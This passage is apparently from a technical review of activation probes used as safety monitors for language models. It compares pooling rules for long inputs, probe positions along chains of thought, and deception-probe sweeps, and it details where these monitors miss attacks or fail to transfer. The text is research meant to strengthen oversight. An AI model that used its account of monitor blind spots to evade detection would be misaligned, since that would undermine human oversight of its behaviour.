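At Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested two alternatives to the mean in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained linear probes on activations from a model in the Claude 3 Sonnet family, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about building biological weapons.

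Their moving-average probe is trained the same way as their mean-pooled probe and differs only in how it scores a new prompt. It converts each token's score to a probability, computes an exponential moving average that gives the newest token half the weight, and uses the highest value of that average as the prompt's score.

Their suffix probe instead appends a question about whether the prompt contains harmful biological information, then reads the final token. The question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant evidence at that token, wherever the evidence appears in the prompt.

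The test set included about 6,500 harmful prompts, of which 2,500 came from people trying to get past an earlier safeguard. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared the probes with separate classifiers of several sizes, using a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-positive rates. The moving-average and suffix probes performed about equally well, and both scored between the classifiers that use about 2% and 9% of the largest model's compute. The mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which uses 0.6%.

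The mean and moving-average probes are trained the same way, so the gap between them comes from the scoring rule. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attribute the gap to dilution in long prompts, but their comparison combines prompts of different lengths, so it doesn't show how quickly the gap grows with length.

The suffix probe, which relies on an appended question, was no more accurate than the moving-average probe in this study and used more compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give illustrative figures of 3% of the model's compute for the suffix probe and 0.1% for the moving-average probe, because the real figures are confidential. The appended question also delays the reply, since the model has to process it first. When they used each probe to decide which prompts a stronger classifier should check, the moving average gave better results for the same total compute.

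Adding a question to the prompt could be more worthwhile when the prompt is very long, because a 50-token question adds 5% to the length of a 1,000-token prompt but less than 0.01% to one of 900,000 tokens. However, the model has to find the harmful passage, and not every model can do this reliably. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, when asked directly whether prompts were harmful, missed 11% of harmful short prompts and 55% of very long ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% of the short prompts and 6% of the very long ones.

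### Gemini prompts of 900,000 tokens

The most demanding published test on long inputs comes from the same study. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 3,200 prompts, none of them long. The long test prompts average over 900,000 tokens, nearly all of them ordinary code from public repositories. Some of these prompts include a harmful request and others a harmless one.

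They compared existing probes with two new designs. Like their attention probes, both first pass each activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector $y_j$ for token $j$. A MultiMax probe has $H$ heads, each with its own weight vector $v_h$. Each head takes its highest score over the whole text, and the probe adds them up:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \; v_h \cdot y_j$$

Because of causal attention, harmless text after a harmful passage can't lower the MultiMax score. Such text can raise the score, though, so MultiMax can still produce false alarms.

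The rolling-attention probe applies attention pooling within each window of ten tokens, then takes the highest window score. For one head, this is

$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

In a ten-token window, a harmful token shares attention weight with nine neighbours instead of 900,000 other tokens, so the length of the text no longer dilutes its score. The window also reduces the effect of isolated spikes. If one token scores 4, the other nine score −1 and all ten have equal weight, the window scores −0.5. This protection is partial because attention can still give the spike most of the weight.

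The design builds on the rolling means of McKenzie and colleagues, which trailed attention, softmax and mean pooling on their much shorter texts.

| Probe | Missed attacks, short inputs | Missed attacks, long inputs | False alarms, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Rolling attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
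| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

On short inputs, the five probes are within about 5 points of one another, so testing only on short prompts would not reveal how they perform on long ones. On long inputs, the mean and ordinary attention probes miss almost all attacks, as expected from the dilution argument. Kramár and colleagues write that attention raises too many false alarms on long contexts, but in these results the problem is missed attacks.

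The moving average has the opposite problem. It puts half the weight on the newest token and 94% on the latest four, so it behaves much like the maximum. Kramár and colleagues also average raw scores, whereas the Anthropic version averages probabilities. A single token can raise an average probability from near 0 to at most about 0.5, but raw scores have no such limit, which may explain some of the false alarms.

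Part of the difference between the probes comes from where the thresholds fall. Kramár and colleagues set them on short prompts, then repeated the analysis with a fifth of the original weight on missed attacks. With this stricter threshold, the moving average missed 4.76% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 4.19% of long harmless prompts, both still worse than the figures for rolling attention in the table. Ordinary attention missed more than before, at 92.21%. Kramár and colleagues didn't test a separate threshold for long inputs, which might help attention more than it helps the mean.

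Small differences in the table could be due to chance. The miss rates for the four probes trained on short inputs are all consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the moving average would have missed four and rolling attention seven. The failures of the mean and ordinary attention are far too large to be due to chance.

### The limits of taking a maximum

MultiMax misses almost no attacks on long inputs, but its false alarm rate varies widely. One version missed 0.4% of attacks and raised false alarms on 7.76% of harmless prompts. A version with 20 heads missed none but raised false alarms on 82.14%. Training with rolling attention and then scoring with MultiMax worked much better, missing 1.73% of attacks and raising false alarms on 1.85% of harmless prompts. But results for probes scored with MultiMax varied more between training runs, which is one reason Kramár and colleagues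 preferred rolling attention for both training and scoring.

AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, was also used to search about 2,500 probe designs. The search started from an ordinary attention probe and arrived at designs similar to MultiMax. The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.72% of long harmless prompts. But the search used some long inputs to judge the designs, so the result is weaker evidence that short training data can be enough.

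An independent test on much shorter inputs also favours MultiMax over the mean. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) inserted a passage of personal information into half of a set of documents and cut every document to 2,048 tokens. On 100 test documents, a MultiMax probe on Qwen3.5-9B was 100% accurate, compared with 72% for a small neural network on the mean activation. The two probes used different layers, so the gap may not come entirely from pooling.

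Zhang and colleagues' own method was also 100% accurate. It works like an appended question, but uses a learned vector instead of words. Only a small extra layer, which some models already use to predict several tokens ahead, processes this vector. This avoids most of the computation an appended question requires. They haven't tested the method on anything close to 900,000 tokens.

Rolling attention looks less impressive in the study by He and colleagues, who tested it on exchanges about chemical weapons. Exchanges in their tests on weapons topics average about 3,000 tokens. The table adds rolling attention and a third model to the comparison in the previous section, using the same version of AUROC:

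| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling attention | 70.1% | 68.0% | 72.4% |
| Softmax-weighted loss | 78.9% | 73.5% | 76.4% |
| Average of the eight highest windows | 81.0% | 75.5% | 77.6% |

He and colleagues object to both a maximum and softmax weighting because a few technical words can dominate the score. Ordinary code contains few such words, which may be why rolling attention did better on the Gemini prompts. They also report that long harmless conversations between experts remain difficult for their method, because sustained technical discussion can produce high scores in many windows.

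Requiring several separate high scores would reduce false alarms that occur by chance. In the earlier example, a harmless text of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of at least one token above the threshold but only a 6% chance of three or more. But a short harmful passage may not contain many separate pieces of evidence. A 50-token passage has room for only three non-overlapping 16-token windows.

### Training on long inputs

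Adding long inputs to the training data can solve the problem without a new pooling rule. The last row of the Gemini table shows an ordinary attention probe whose training data also included long inputs, and it performs as well as rolling attention. This suggests that the original attention probe failed because of its training data, not because attention pooling doesn't work on long texts.

Training a probe with long inputs included cost 22 times as much as training on short inputs alone. The activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory, so Kramár and colleagues had to build a system that kept moving data in and out. For a model as wide as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, one layer's activations for a 900,000-token text take up about 15 GB. The extra cost may be acceptable to a company training one probe for a widely used model, but it matters more to a researcher comparing thousands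 of designs.

When training and test data come from the same source, the new designs offer no advantage over ordinary attention. On nine public datasets with Gemma 2 9B, ordinary attention had a median AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.979 for both rolling attention and MultiMax. A logistic regression from earlier work scored 0.951.

The linear probe that Kramár and colleagues trained themselves scored only 0.814. They think the cause was their training settings, which they had tuned for larger probes. The same settings may have lowered the linear probes' scores in the Gemini tests, so those results probably understate what a well-trained linear probe can do. The settings don't explain the contrast between the mean and the moving average, though, because both use a probe trained on mean scores.

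Hallucination probes provide some further evidence for including long texts in the training data. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on short answers fell about 0.10 AUROC behind on long ones, while probes trained only on long answers fell less than 0.05 behind on short ones. The short answers were replies to trivia questions, so the difference may reflect subject matter as well as length.

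Long training texts can also let a probe score well just by detecting length, if most of the harmful examples are long and most of the harmless ones are short. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found this problem in standard tests of probes for malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads. Text lengths and position in the conversation gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without any activations. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data reduced the false-alarm rate from 41–80% to 4–27% across six models. Kramár and colleagues built their harmful and harmless long prompts in much the same way, so length alone is unlikely to separate them.

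### Reading fewer tokens

Training on every tenth token of a long input would reduce the 15 GB per text to 1.5 GB. This sampling would always include five tokens of a 50-token passage, whereas taking every hundredth token would miss the passage half the time. Reading fewer tokens also leaves fewer chances for a false alarm. Under the earlier assumptions, taking the maximum over every tenth token would raise a false alarm on 8.6% of harmless 900,000-token texts, compared with 59% when every token is read.

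The pooling window would have to change as well. Ten tokens sampled at stride 10 span 100 tokens of text, so the harmful passage fills at most half of the window. With equal weights, the window's score drops from 4 to 1.5. A researcher who builds the long texts knows where the harmful request is, and could instead store all of its tokens and sample only the surrounding text.

No published work seems to test stride or random sampling at this length, in training or in use. Kramár and colleagues also didn't test probes that read every layer or monitors that flag a reply partway through, and their test prompts leave a gap between 10,000 and 900,000 tokens. For linear probes, an obvious next test is a smoother moving average, such as the one Anthropic adopted in its later work, which gives the newest score a weight of 0.1. Trying it requires no retraining, and if token scores vary independently,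 it has less than a sixth of the variance of an average with a weight of 0.5.

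## Where to read along a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it gives an answer. It can run to thousands of tokens, and what a probe is meant to detect may become true only partway through. For example, a model asked for a capital city may represent the answer before it starts writing, while a model asked to count the sevens in a long string of digits can't represent the total until it has counted them.

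Studies of where to read a chain of thought disagree partly because they test different things. Some test whether a probe can read the answer before the reasoning starts, some track how the answer develops as the model writes, and some test whether a single token's activation is enough to read the answer or the probe needs the whole sequence. Most train probes to predict the model's own final answer, whether or not it is correct.

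### Before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small instruction-tuned models on four kinds of yes/no question. Each prompt contained four solved examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The probes read the final colon. They used the difference of means from 500 questions, and these are their AUROCs on 500 others:

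| Questions about | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social norms | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

Probe scores are lowest on logical deduction, where written reasoning helps most. Writing out its reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on that task from 65.4% to 89.6%, so the model probably works out many of these answers while writing. Each probe score is from the layer that did best on the test questions, which inflates the score slightly.

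A high score here doesn't prove that the model has settled on an answer. The models are usually right about anachronisms, so a probe that detects the anachronism itself, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima, will also predict the answer. Cox and colleagues accept that their probes recover general concepts such as implausibility rather than a feature specific to the model's own answer.

Their experiments that edited the reasoning text give more direct evidence. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with a misleading chain of thought, 52% to 78% of answers on the anachronism task changed. The probe therefore seems to detect an initial answer that later reasoning can overturn.

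The result only partly carries over to reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to think at length. On GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the same method exceeded 0.9 on anachronisms but did considerably worse on the other three tasks.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found an early signal in another reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, strong enough to be useful on easy questions. Their probe, Tele-Lens, is a small nonlinear network that predicts the final answer from one token's activation. They let the model write five tokens of reasoning and skipped the rest if the probe was confident, which happened on 16.2% of commonsense questions, 12.4% of general-knowledge questions and none of the digit-counting problems. Average accuracy across their 12 tasks fell by 0.03 points.

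*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes can predict within the first few reasoning tokens whether a solution will be correct, even after balancing the problems by difficulty. But predicting correctness is different from predicting the answer, because a probe might detect that the model is good at this type of problem before its activations contain any particular answer.

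### How the answer develops

Arithmetic problems show most clearly when an answer forms, because researchers can control which steps each problem needs. *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki et al., 2024) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and trained a separate linear probe for every layer and token position. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe on tokens before the reasoning predicted the value of A only 18% of the time. Accuracy first passed 90% in the equation that states A's value, then reached 100%.

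Xu and colleagues found an equally late jump when Qwen3-32B had to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times. The probability their probe gave the right answer rose from 0.51, about chance, after the next-to-last digit to 0.94 after the last.

Longer reasoning can also have a sudden turning point. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its confidence. For GPT-OSS 20B on competition maths, the largest rise in confidence from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. Across four datasets, it came after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens in Gemma 4 26B and 43–68% in GPT-OSS 20B.

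They excluded problems that the model could solve without reasoning and problems where reasoning added little confidence. Their figures therefore cover only problems where reasoning helps, and don't conflict with the early answers that Cox and colleagues found.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) also included easy questions. They gave DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B four-option questions from MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of the general-knowledge test MMLU) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). They predicted each final answer from a partial chain of thought in three ways: with an attention probe, by forcing the model to answer immediately, and by asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to infer the answer from the text.

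On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were well above chance from the beginning, and the text monitor reached similar accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues call this kind of reasoning performative, because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided. On GPQA, the accuracy of all three methods started much lower and improved together.

They measured the mismatch by comparing how quickly the probe and the monitor improved. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA, which suggests that difficulty matters a lot, but the difference was much smaller for GPT-OSS (0.435 and 0.227). Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the task. Either way, a position that works for one model may come too early or too late for another.

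The gradual rise on GPQA could come from averaging over chains in which the answer forms suddenly. Suppose the probe's accuracy on each chain jumps from 25% to 100% at a single sentence, and these jumps are spread evenly between 20% and 80% of the way through. The average over many chains then rises in a straight line between those two points.

### One token or the whole sequence

Boppana and colleagues trained attention probes, which can weigh every token up to the point of prediction, including those in the question. They scored these probes by averaging accuracy over all positions in a response and then over all questions. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, the attention probe at the best layer reached 87.98% accuracy. The best linear probe, which read one token at a time, reached 31.85%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

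Cox and colleagues also read a single token and got AUROCs above 0.9, but the two experiments differ in almost every other respect:

| | Cox and colleagues | Boppana and colleagues, linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Five instruction-tuned models, up to 9B | DeepSeek-R1, 671B |
| Token | The same colon in every prompt | Any token in the response |
| Label | Yes or no | A, B, C or D |
| Questions | One kind per probe | 57 subjects |
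| Prompt | Four solved examples | No examples |
| Score | AUROC at one position | Accuracy averaged over positions |

Differences in the token and the label probably explain much of the gap. A model can store a summary in the same form each time at a fixed colon, but a probe that reads any token must also work on commas, digits and the middles of words. The label "implausible" also means the same thing across sports questions, while option B might be a treaty in one question and an enzyme in the next.

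The studies agree more than their headline scores suggest. On MMLU, the attention probes were also well above chance before the reasoning began. They can still use those early tokens later in the chain, but a linear probe at token 500 can read only the activation at that token. A similar limit may explain why activation readers described backtracking better from 50 tokens than from one.

The linear probe's failure is weaker evidence than its score suggests, because Boppana and colleagues trained it with settings they had chosen for attention probes. Those settings matter, since even the attention probe scored only about 25.5% with a learning rate a hundredth as large. The linear probe might have done better with settings chosen for it.

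They also trained an attention probe on random labels, which scored 28.24%, and took this as evidence that attention probes read out the answer rather than compute it. But a probe trained on random labels learns nothing about the real answers, so it would fail on new questions no matter how much it could compute. The control rules out some evaluation errors, but an attention probe could still be combining clues from several tokens into an answer the model hasn't yet reached.

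### Absent, or encoded differently

A shared linear probe would fail if every token held the answer in a different form, so its failure doesn't establish that the answer is missing from some tokens, as Boppana and colleagues infer it is. Suppose the activation at a comma moves in direction $v$ when the answer is yes and $-v$ when it is no, and the activation at a full stop moves in direction $-v$ for yes and $v$ for no. The answer can then be read perfectly from either token, but if commas and full stops are equally common, the difference of means over all tokens is zero.

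An experiment to separate these explanations would train four probes on the same layer of the same chains of thought, each with its own tuned settings:

1. one linear probe shared by all positions;
2. a separate linear probe for each position;
3. one small nonlinear probe that reads a single token and is shared by all positions;
4. an attention probe over all tokens so far.

If the separate probes succeed where the shared one fails, the tokens contain the answer but encode it differently at different positions. Applying each separate probe at other positions would then show how quickly the encoding changes. If only the attention probe succeeds, the answer is probably absent from the current token, or at least hard to extract from it.

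This works only if each position plays the same role in every text. The templates of Kudo and colleagues guarantee that, and their separate probes already cover the second item on the list. In ordinary reasoning, token 200 may be a digit in one chain and a comma in another, so a researcher would have to group tokens by role and train, say, one probe for full stops and another for the word "Wait". Each group would also need the same number of training examples, or a rare token might seem to lack the answer only because its probe had too little data.

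Single tokens may carry some of the information. Xu and colleagues used one nonlinear probe for all positions and still found an early signal on MMLU. This doesn't settle the question, because the signal was weaker than the answers Qwen3-32B gave with its reasoning switched off, and both the model and the probe differ from those of Boppana and colleagues.

### Nine tests on reasoning

The final answer is only one of the things a monitor might read. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, introduces nine tasks, mostly on the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, and compares linear probes with attention probes on most of them. The table shows five of the tasks. Unless otherwise noted, scores are the true-positive rate times the true-negative rate, so guessing gives 0.25.

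| What the probe predicts | Data like the training data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model will soon stop reasoning | Both well ahead of language-model monitors | Both above 0.90 AUROC |
| Whether a professor's hint swayed the answer | Linear 0.66, attention 0.60 | Attention 0.67, the best of any method; linear below its earlier score |
| Whether agreement with the user is sycophantic | Linear 0.81 | Both near chance |
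| Whether the reasoning will raise or lower the model's stated confidence | No method above 0.48 | Both near zero; attention about 0.6 AUROC |
| How undecided the model is (share of variance explained) | Attention 0.42, linear below 0 | Attention −0.88, linear below 0 |

The first and last rows suggest that the best input depends on the label. If the label is whether the model is about to stop, it concerns the next few dozen tokens, so the current activation is a natural input. The model's uncertainty between four options may depend on evidence from many earlier sentences, and only the attention probe predicted it at all.

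Even that result didn't carry over to other datasets. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that the probe detects something real but maps it to the wrong scale, because average indecision varies widely between datasets. Thresholds chosen on the original data also explain part of the drop on other tasks, where AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, often fell less.

The comparison doesn't cleanly test one token against many, because Ivanova and colleagues describe the linear probe's input as the last token but also tried different ways of combining tokens when they tuned it. The test on stopping used only 58 partial chains. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a conference paper on the same tasks, concludes that no method dominates.

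### Ways to sample a chain

Someone who can't store every token can choose which ones to keep in several ways. The table applies these methods to chains of 400 and 8,000 tokens, assuming 20 tokens per sentence.

| Scheme | Readings, short chain | Readings, long chain | Possible while the model writes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 100 tokens | 4 | 80 | Yes |
| End of each sentence | 20 | 400 | Yes |
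| At 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the length | 4 | 4 | No, the final length is unknown |
| The five most informative tokens | 5 | 5 | Only provisionally |

Reading at a fixed token interval covers the chain evenly but lands on arbitrary words. Sentence ends give the probe similar tokens each time, and each comes after a complete thought. Scalena and colleagues read activations at these positions, though they note that a model's answer may become fixed mid-sentence. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* finds the ends of steps by matching text patterns, which is easy when the steps follow a set format.

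When Ivanova and colleagues measured how undecided the model was, they used at most 30 sentence ends from each chain so that long chains wouldn't dominate the data.

Words such as "Wait" don't reliably show when an answer changes, which limits their use as places to read. Boppana and colleagues found about half as many reconsiderations, realisations and backtracks per step in DeepSeek-R1's most confident MMLU responses as in the others (0.020 against 0.045). Within a response, however, these moments didn't consistently coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction.

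Reading at a fixed fraction of the chain samples different stages of reasoning in short and long chains. Suppose both chains in the table reach a first answer at token 300. The halfway point of the short chain is token 200, before that answer, while the halfway point of the long one is token 4,000, where the model may be rechecking its work. A probe trained on halfway activations would mix these two stages. If hard problems produce longer chains, a difference between easy and hard problems at the halfway point may come from the stage of reasoning rather than from difficulty.

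A probe that follows the reasoning avoids this problem. Scalena and colleagues trained a small attention probe on the ends of the most recent sentences and used it to decide when to stop the reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, stopping at the first sentence where the probe detected a final answer saved 39% of the reasoning tokens and kept 89% of the full chains' accuracy. Waiting for five such sentences in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. The probe did better than cutting every chain at a fixed fraction on this dataset and three others.

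Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a shorter account of the work by Boppana and colleagues, reports similar savings for DeepSeek-R1. Stopping generation when the attention probe reached 95% confidence and using its prediction as the answer saved 67.7% of tokens on MMLU and kept 96.7% of the accuracy. On GPQA, it saved 33.4% of tokens with no loss of accuracy.

### Training on partial chains

An attention probe has to see partial chains in training if it is going to read them in use. In a complete chain, the easiest evidence is usually near the end, where the model states its conclusion. Suppose a chain has 1,000 tokens and the probe's query scores are 6 higher at the ten tokens of the conclusion than elsewhere. Those ten tokens get

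$$\frac{10\,e^6}{10\,e^6 + 990} \approx 0.80$$

of the weight, so training does little to shape how the probe treats the rest. Halfway through a new chain, there is no conclusion to attend to. The weights still have to add up to 1, so they fall on tokens the probe has hardly learned to use. A poor prediction at that point doesn't show that the activations lack the answer.

Boppana and colleagues avoid this by training on responses cut off at random points. This resembles the stochastic regime, except that the probe keeps every token before the cut. Scalena and colleagues instead give their probe a fixed number of recent sentences, so its input is about the same size early and late in a chain.

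A linear probe trained only on final tokens can have a similar problem. Even a probe trained at a fixed token outside the reasoning may not transfer to tokens inside it. For example, the evaluation-awareness probe of Donnelly and colleagues performed best just before the reasoning and close to chance halfway through.

### Pivot positions

Xu and colleagues propose that a few positions, which they call pivots, can represent the uncertainty of a whole chain. Most tokens in a chain of thought are easy to predict, so averaging over all of them hides the few steps where the reasoning could go wrong.

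They tested this by using uncertainty to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. For Qwen3-32B, whose chains averaged more than 7,000 tokens, they compared the average uncertainty over all tokens with the average over the 100 most uncertain tokens. They measured uncertainty from the model's next-token probabilities rather than its activations. The table gives the mean AUROC over eight tasks.

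| Measure | All tokens | 100 pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Self-certainty | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The gain isn't universal. On competition maths, using pivots lowered the AUROC for entropy from 0.92 to 0.70.

Xu and colleagues needed even fewer positions when they used their answer probe on a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the tasks. They averaged the probe's uncertainty over the tokens where it was most confident about the final answer. Using five tokens gave an AUROC of 0.69 and using 50 gave 0.64, while the best measure based on next-token probabilities over the whole chain gave 0.60. Some of that advantage comes from using a trained probe, but the drop from five tokens to 50 suggests that using only the most confident tokens also helps.

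The answer probe's pivots cluster near the end of the chain, where the answer has usually formed, while the other pivots, the most uncertain tokens, are spread throughout. Finding either kind requires scoring every token, so pivots work as a pooling rule but don't reduce the number of activations a monitor has to read. Xu and colleagues used a nonlinear probe, so it's unclear whether a linear one would find equally useful positions.

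## How much the sampling choice matters, and how it can mislead

The best evidence that layers and tokens matter little comes from Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, who trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. They used the design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which the assistant makes the same statement once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. Across the probes they varied the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer, and the response tokens whose activations they averaged. They then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC came from each choice, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B:

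| Source of variance | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Everything else | 23.6% | 18.4% |

Natarajan and colleagues then fixed the layer and tokens and varied only the instructions. Probes trained with the original instructions averaged an AUROC of 0.689 over ten test sets. The best single instruction pair, chosen on separate validation data, raised the average to 0.721. On a test set where the model lies about facts it knows, a pair about giving convenient answers raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. They picked that pair after seeing the test results, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated.

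Kumar's experiments on Gemma 3 also support improving the training data. With the layer and token unchanged, adding responses in four styles, such as pirate speech, to the training set raised the average AUROC on four other styles from 0.916 to 0.979 for the 4B model and from 0.921 to 0.983 for the 27B model.

Choosing a better layer didn't make up for training on the wrong data, either. Kumar trained probes on one kind of deception and tested them on another, using the layer that worked best for the second kind. These probes averaged 0.663 on the 12B model and 0.574 on the 27B model, while probes trained and tested on the same kind scored at least 0.998. It's unclear how much changing the layer helped, because the starting scores in this comparison don't match those in the paper's main transfer results.

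### How to read a share of the variance

Suppose a sweep produces probes with AUROCs $y_i$ and an overall average $\bar{y}$. For one choice, such as the layer, let $n_a$ be the number of probes that use option $a$ and $\bar{y}_a$ their average AUROC. If every combination of options appears equally often, the share of the variance due to that choice is

$$\frac{\sum_a n_a(\bar{y}_a - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

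One choice's share of the variance depends on what else the researcher varied, because the denominator includes the variation from all the other choices. For example, a researcher might test two sets of instructions with two sets of tokens, A and B. The probes score 0.60 on A and 0.62 on B with the first instructions, and 0.80 and 0.82 with the second. The tokens account for 1% of the variance. If the two sets of instructions instead performed almost equally well, the scores might be 0.70 and 0.72 with one and 0.71 and 0.73 with the other. Switching from A to B would still add 0.02, but the tokens would account for 80% of the variance.

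The share is also a ratio of squares, which makes small effects look smaller. On Gemma, the instructions' share is 118 times the tokens' share, but the typical difference they make is only about 11 times as large. If the 2,000 AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.1, the best and worst of five token options could differ by up to 0.025 with a share of 0.6%. Several differences between pooling rules in earlier sections are no larger than that.

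Averages can also hide effects. If one choice of tokens adds 0.05 with half of the instructions and subtracts 0.05 with the other half, its share is zero. That variation goes into "everything else", along with noise.

### Why other studies found large effects

Natarajan and colleagues compared layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma's 42, which are between about 48% and 74% of the way up, a range where probes often perform similarly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tests ten depths. For truthfulness on Gemma 3 12B, AUROC was 0.821 an eighth of the way up, 0.971 halfway and 0.949 at seven eighths. The variance in AUROC across all ten depths is about 34 times the variance across the three depths closest to those of layers 20, 25 and 31.

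If the layer's contribution in the deception sweep grew by the same factor and nothing else changed, its share would rise from 2.7% to about 49%. The model and the task are different, so this is only a rough guide to how much the result depends on leaving out the early layers.

The token options were also similar to one another. They were the first five tokens of the response, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, and the chat-template tokens. On a 15-token statement, the first ten tokens are the same as all but the last five, and the first five are the same as all but the last ten. The sweep didn't include the last token alone, the maximum over tokens, or attention pooling.

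With the training design, choosing tokens carefully can improve results only a little, because the instruction can affect every token of the statement, so most spans contain the signal. By contrast, in the error-detection study by Orgad and colleagues, the evidence was concentrated at the answer, and probing the right token raised AUROC by up to 0.18.

The sweep also left out long inputs. On those, Kramár and colleagues cut the share of missed attacks from 99% to 2% by changing only how they pooled the scores.

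Unlike layers and tokens, instructions also determine what the probe learns to detect. One pair contrasts plain answers with white lies, and another real sources with invented ones. Of the 57 pairs Natarajan and colleagues wrote, seven were controls about behaviour other than deception, such as joking. If the sweep included those controls, their poor performance would have widened the spread and raised the instructions' share.

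The result therefore supports using a fixed middle layer and averaging over tokens when a probe detects a general attitude in short replies. It gives little guidance for labels that depend on one word, or for inputs of very different lengths.

### A token that already contains the answer

A poor choice of tokens can also make a probe seem to detect something that it doesn't. The simplest case is a token that reveals the answer.

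Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, to assign photographs of scenes to one of four emotional categories. Zhou also used linear probes to predict the category that human annotators had given each scene, and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each category, so guessing gives 0.250.

| Where the probe reads | Balanced accuracy at layer 0 |
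|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.250 |
| First token of the answer | 0.661 |

Layer 0 is the embedding, which contains only the token's identity. The last token of the prompt is the same for every image, so a layer 0 probe there can't do better than chance. The first token of the answer depends on the category the model has chosen. The model's own answers had a balanced accuracy of 0.657, almost the same as the probe's, as one would expect if the probe was just reading the answer.

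At the last token of the prompt, accuracy rose with depth and reached 0.714 at layer 22. Someone who probed only the answer token would have wrongly concluded that the model represents the emotion in a scene from the first layer.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the probe is for. A monitor that checks answers for errors needs to read the answer, but a study of what the model recognises before it answers has to use an earlier token, since otherwise the probe only repeats the model's output.

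### Instructions that give away the label

Many deception datasets have a similar problem with the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. If every deceptive example follows an instruction to lie and every honest example follows an instruction to be truthful, a probe can get a perfect score by detecting which instruction was given. It can do this from any token after the instruction, because attention can carry information about the instruction to later tokens, starting in the first layer.

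This may explain why Kumar's probes were already nearly perfect in the first few layers of all four Gemma models, which seems too early for a model to have computed that its answer is false. Because of this risk, Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best layer.

That rule removes the most suspect layers but doesn't remove the leak, because layers add to the residual stream and information about the instruction can remain there at every later depth. As described earlier, the chosen probes also scored about equally well on responses where the model had been told to lie but gave the correct answer.

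Kumar also trained a text-only classifier based on word counts. Its AUROC was about 0.55 on the two smaller models and below 0.5 on the two larger ones, so the wording of the responses doesn't explain the probes' near-perfect scores. But this classifier can't have seen the instructions, or it would have been nearly perfect too. A text-only baseline is a fair comparison only if it includes all the text that can affect the activation, including the system prompt.

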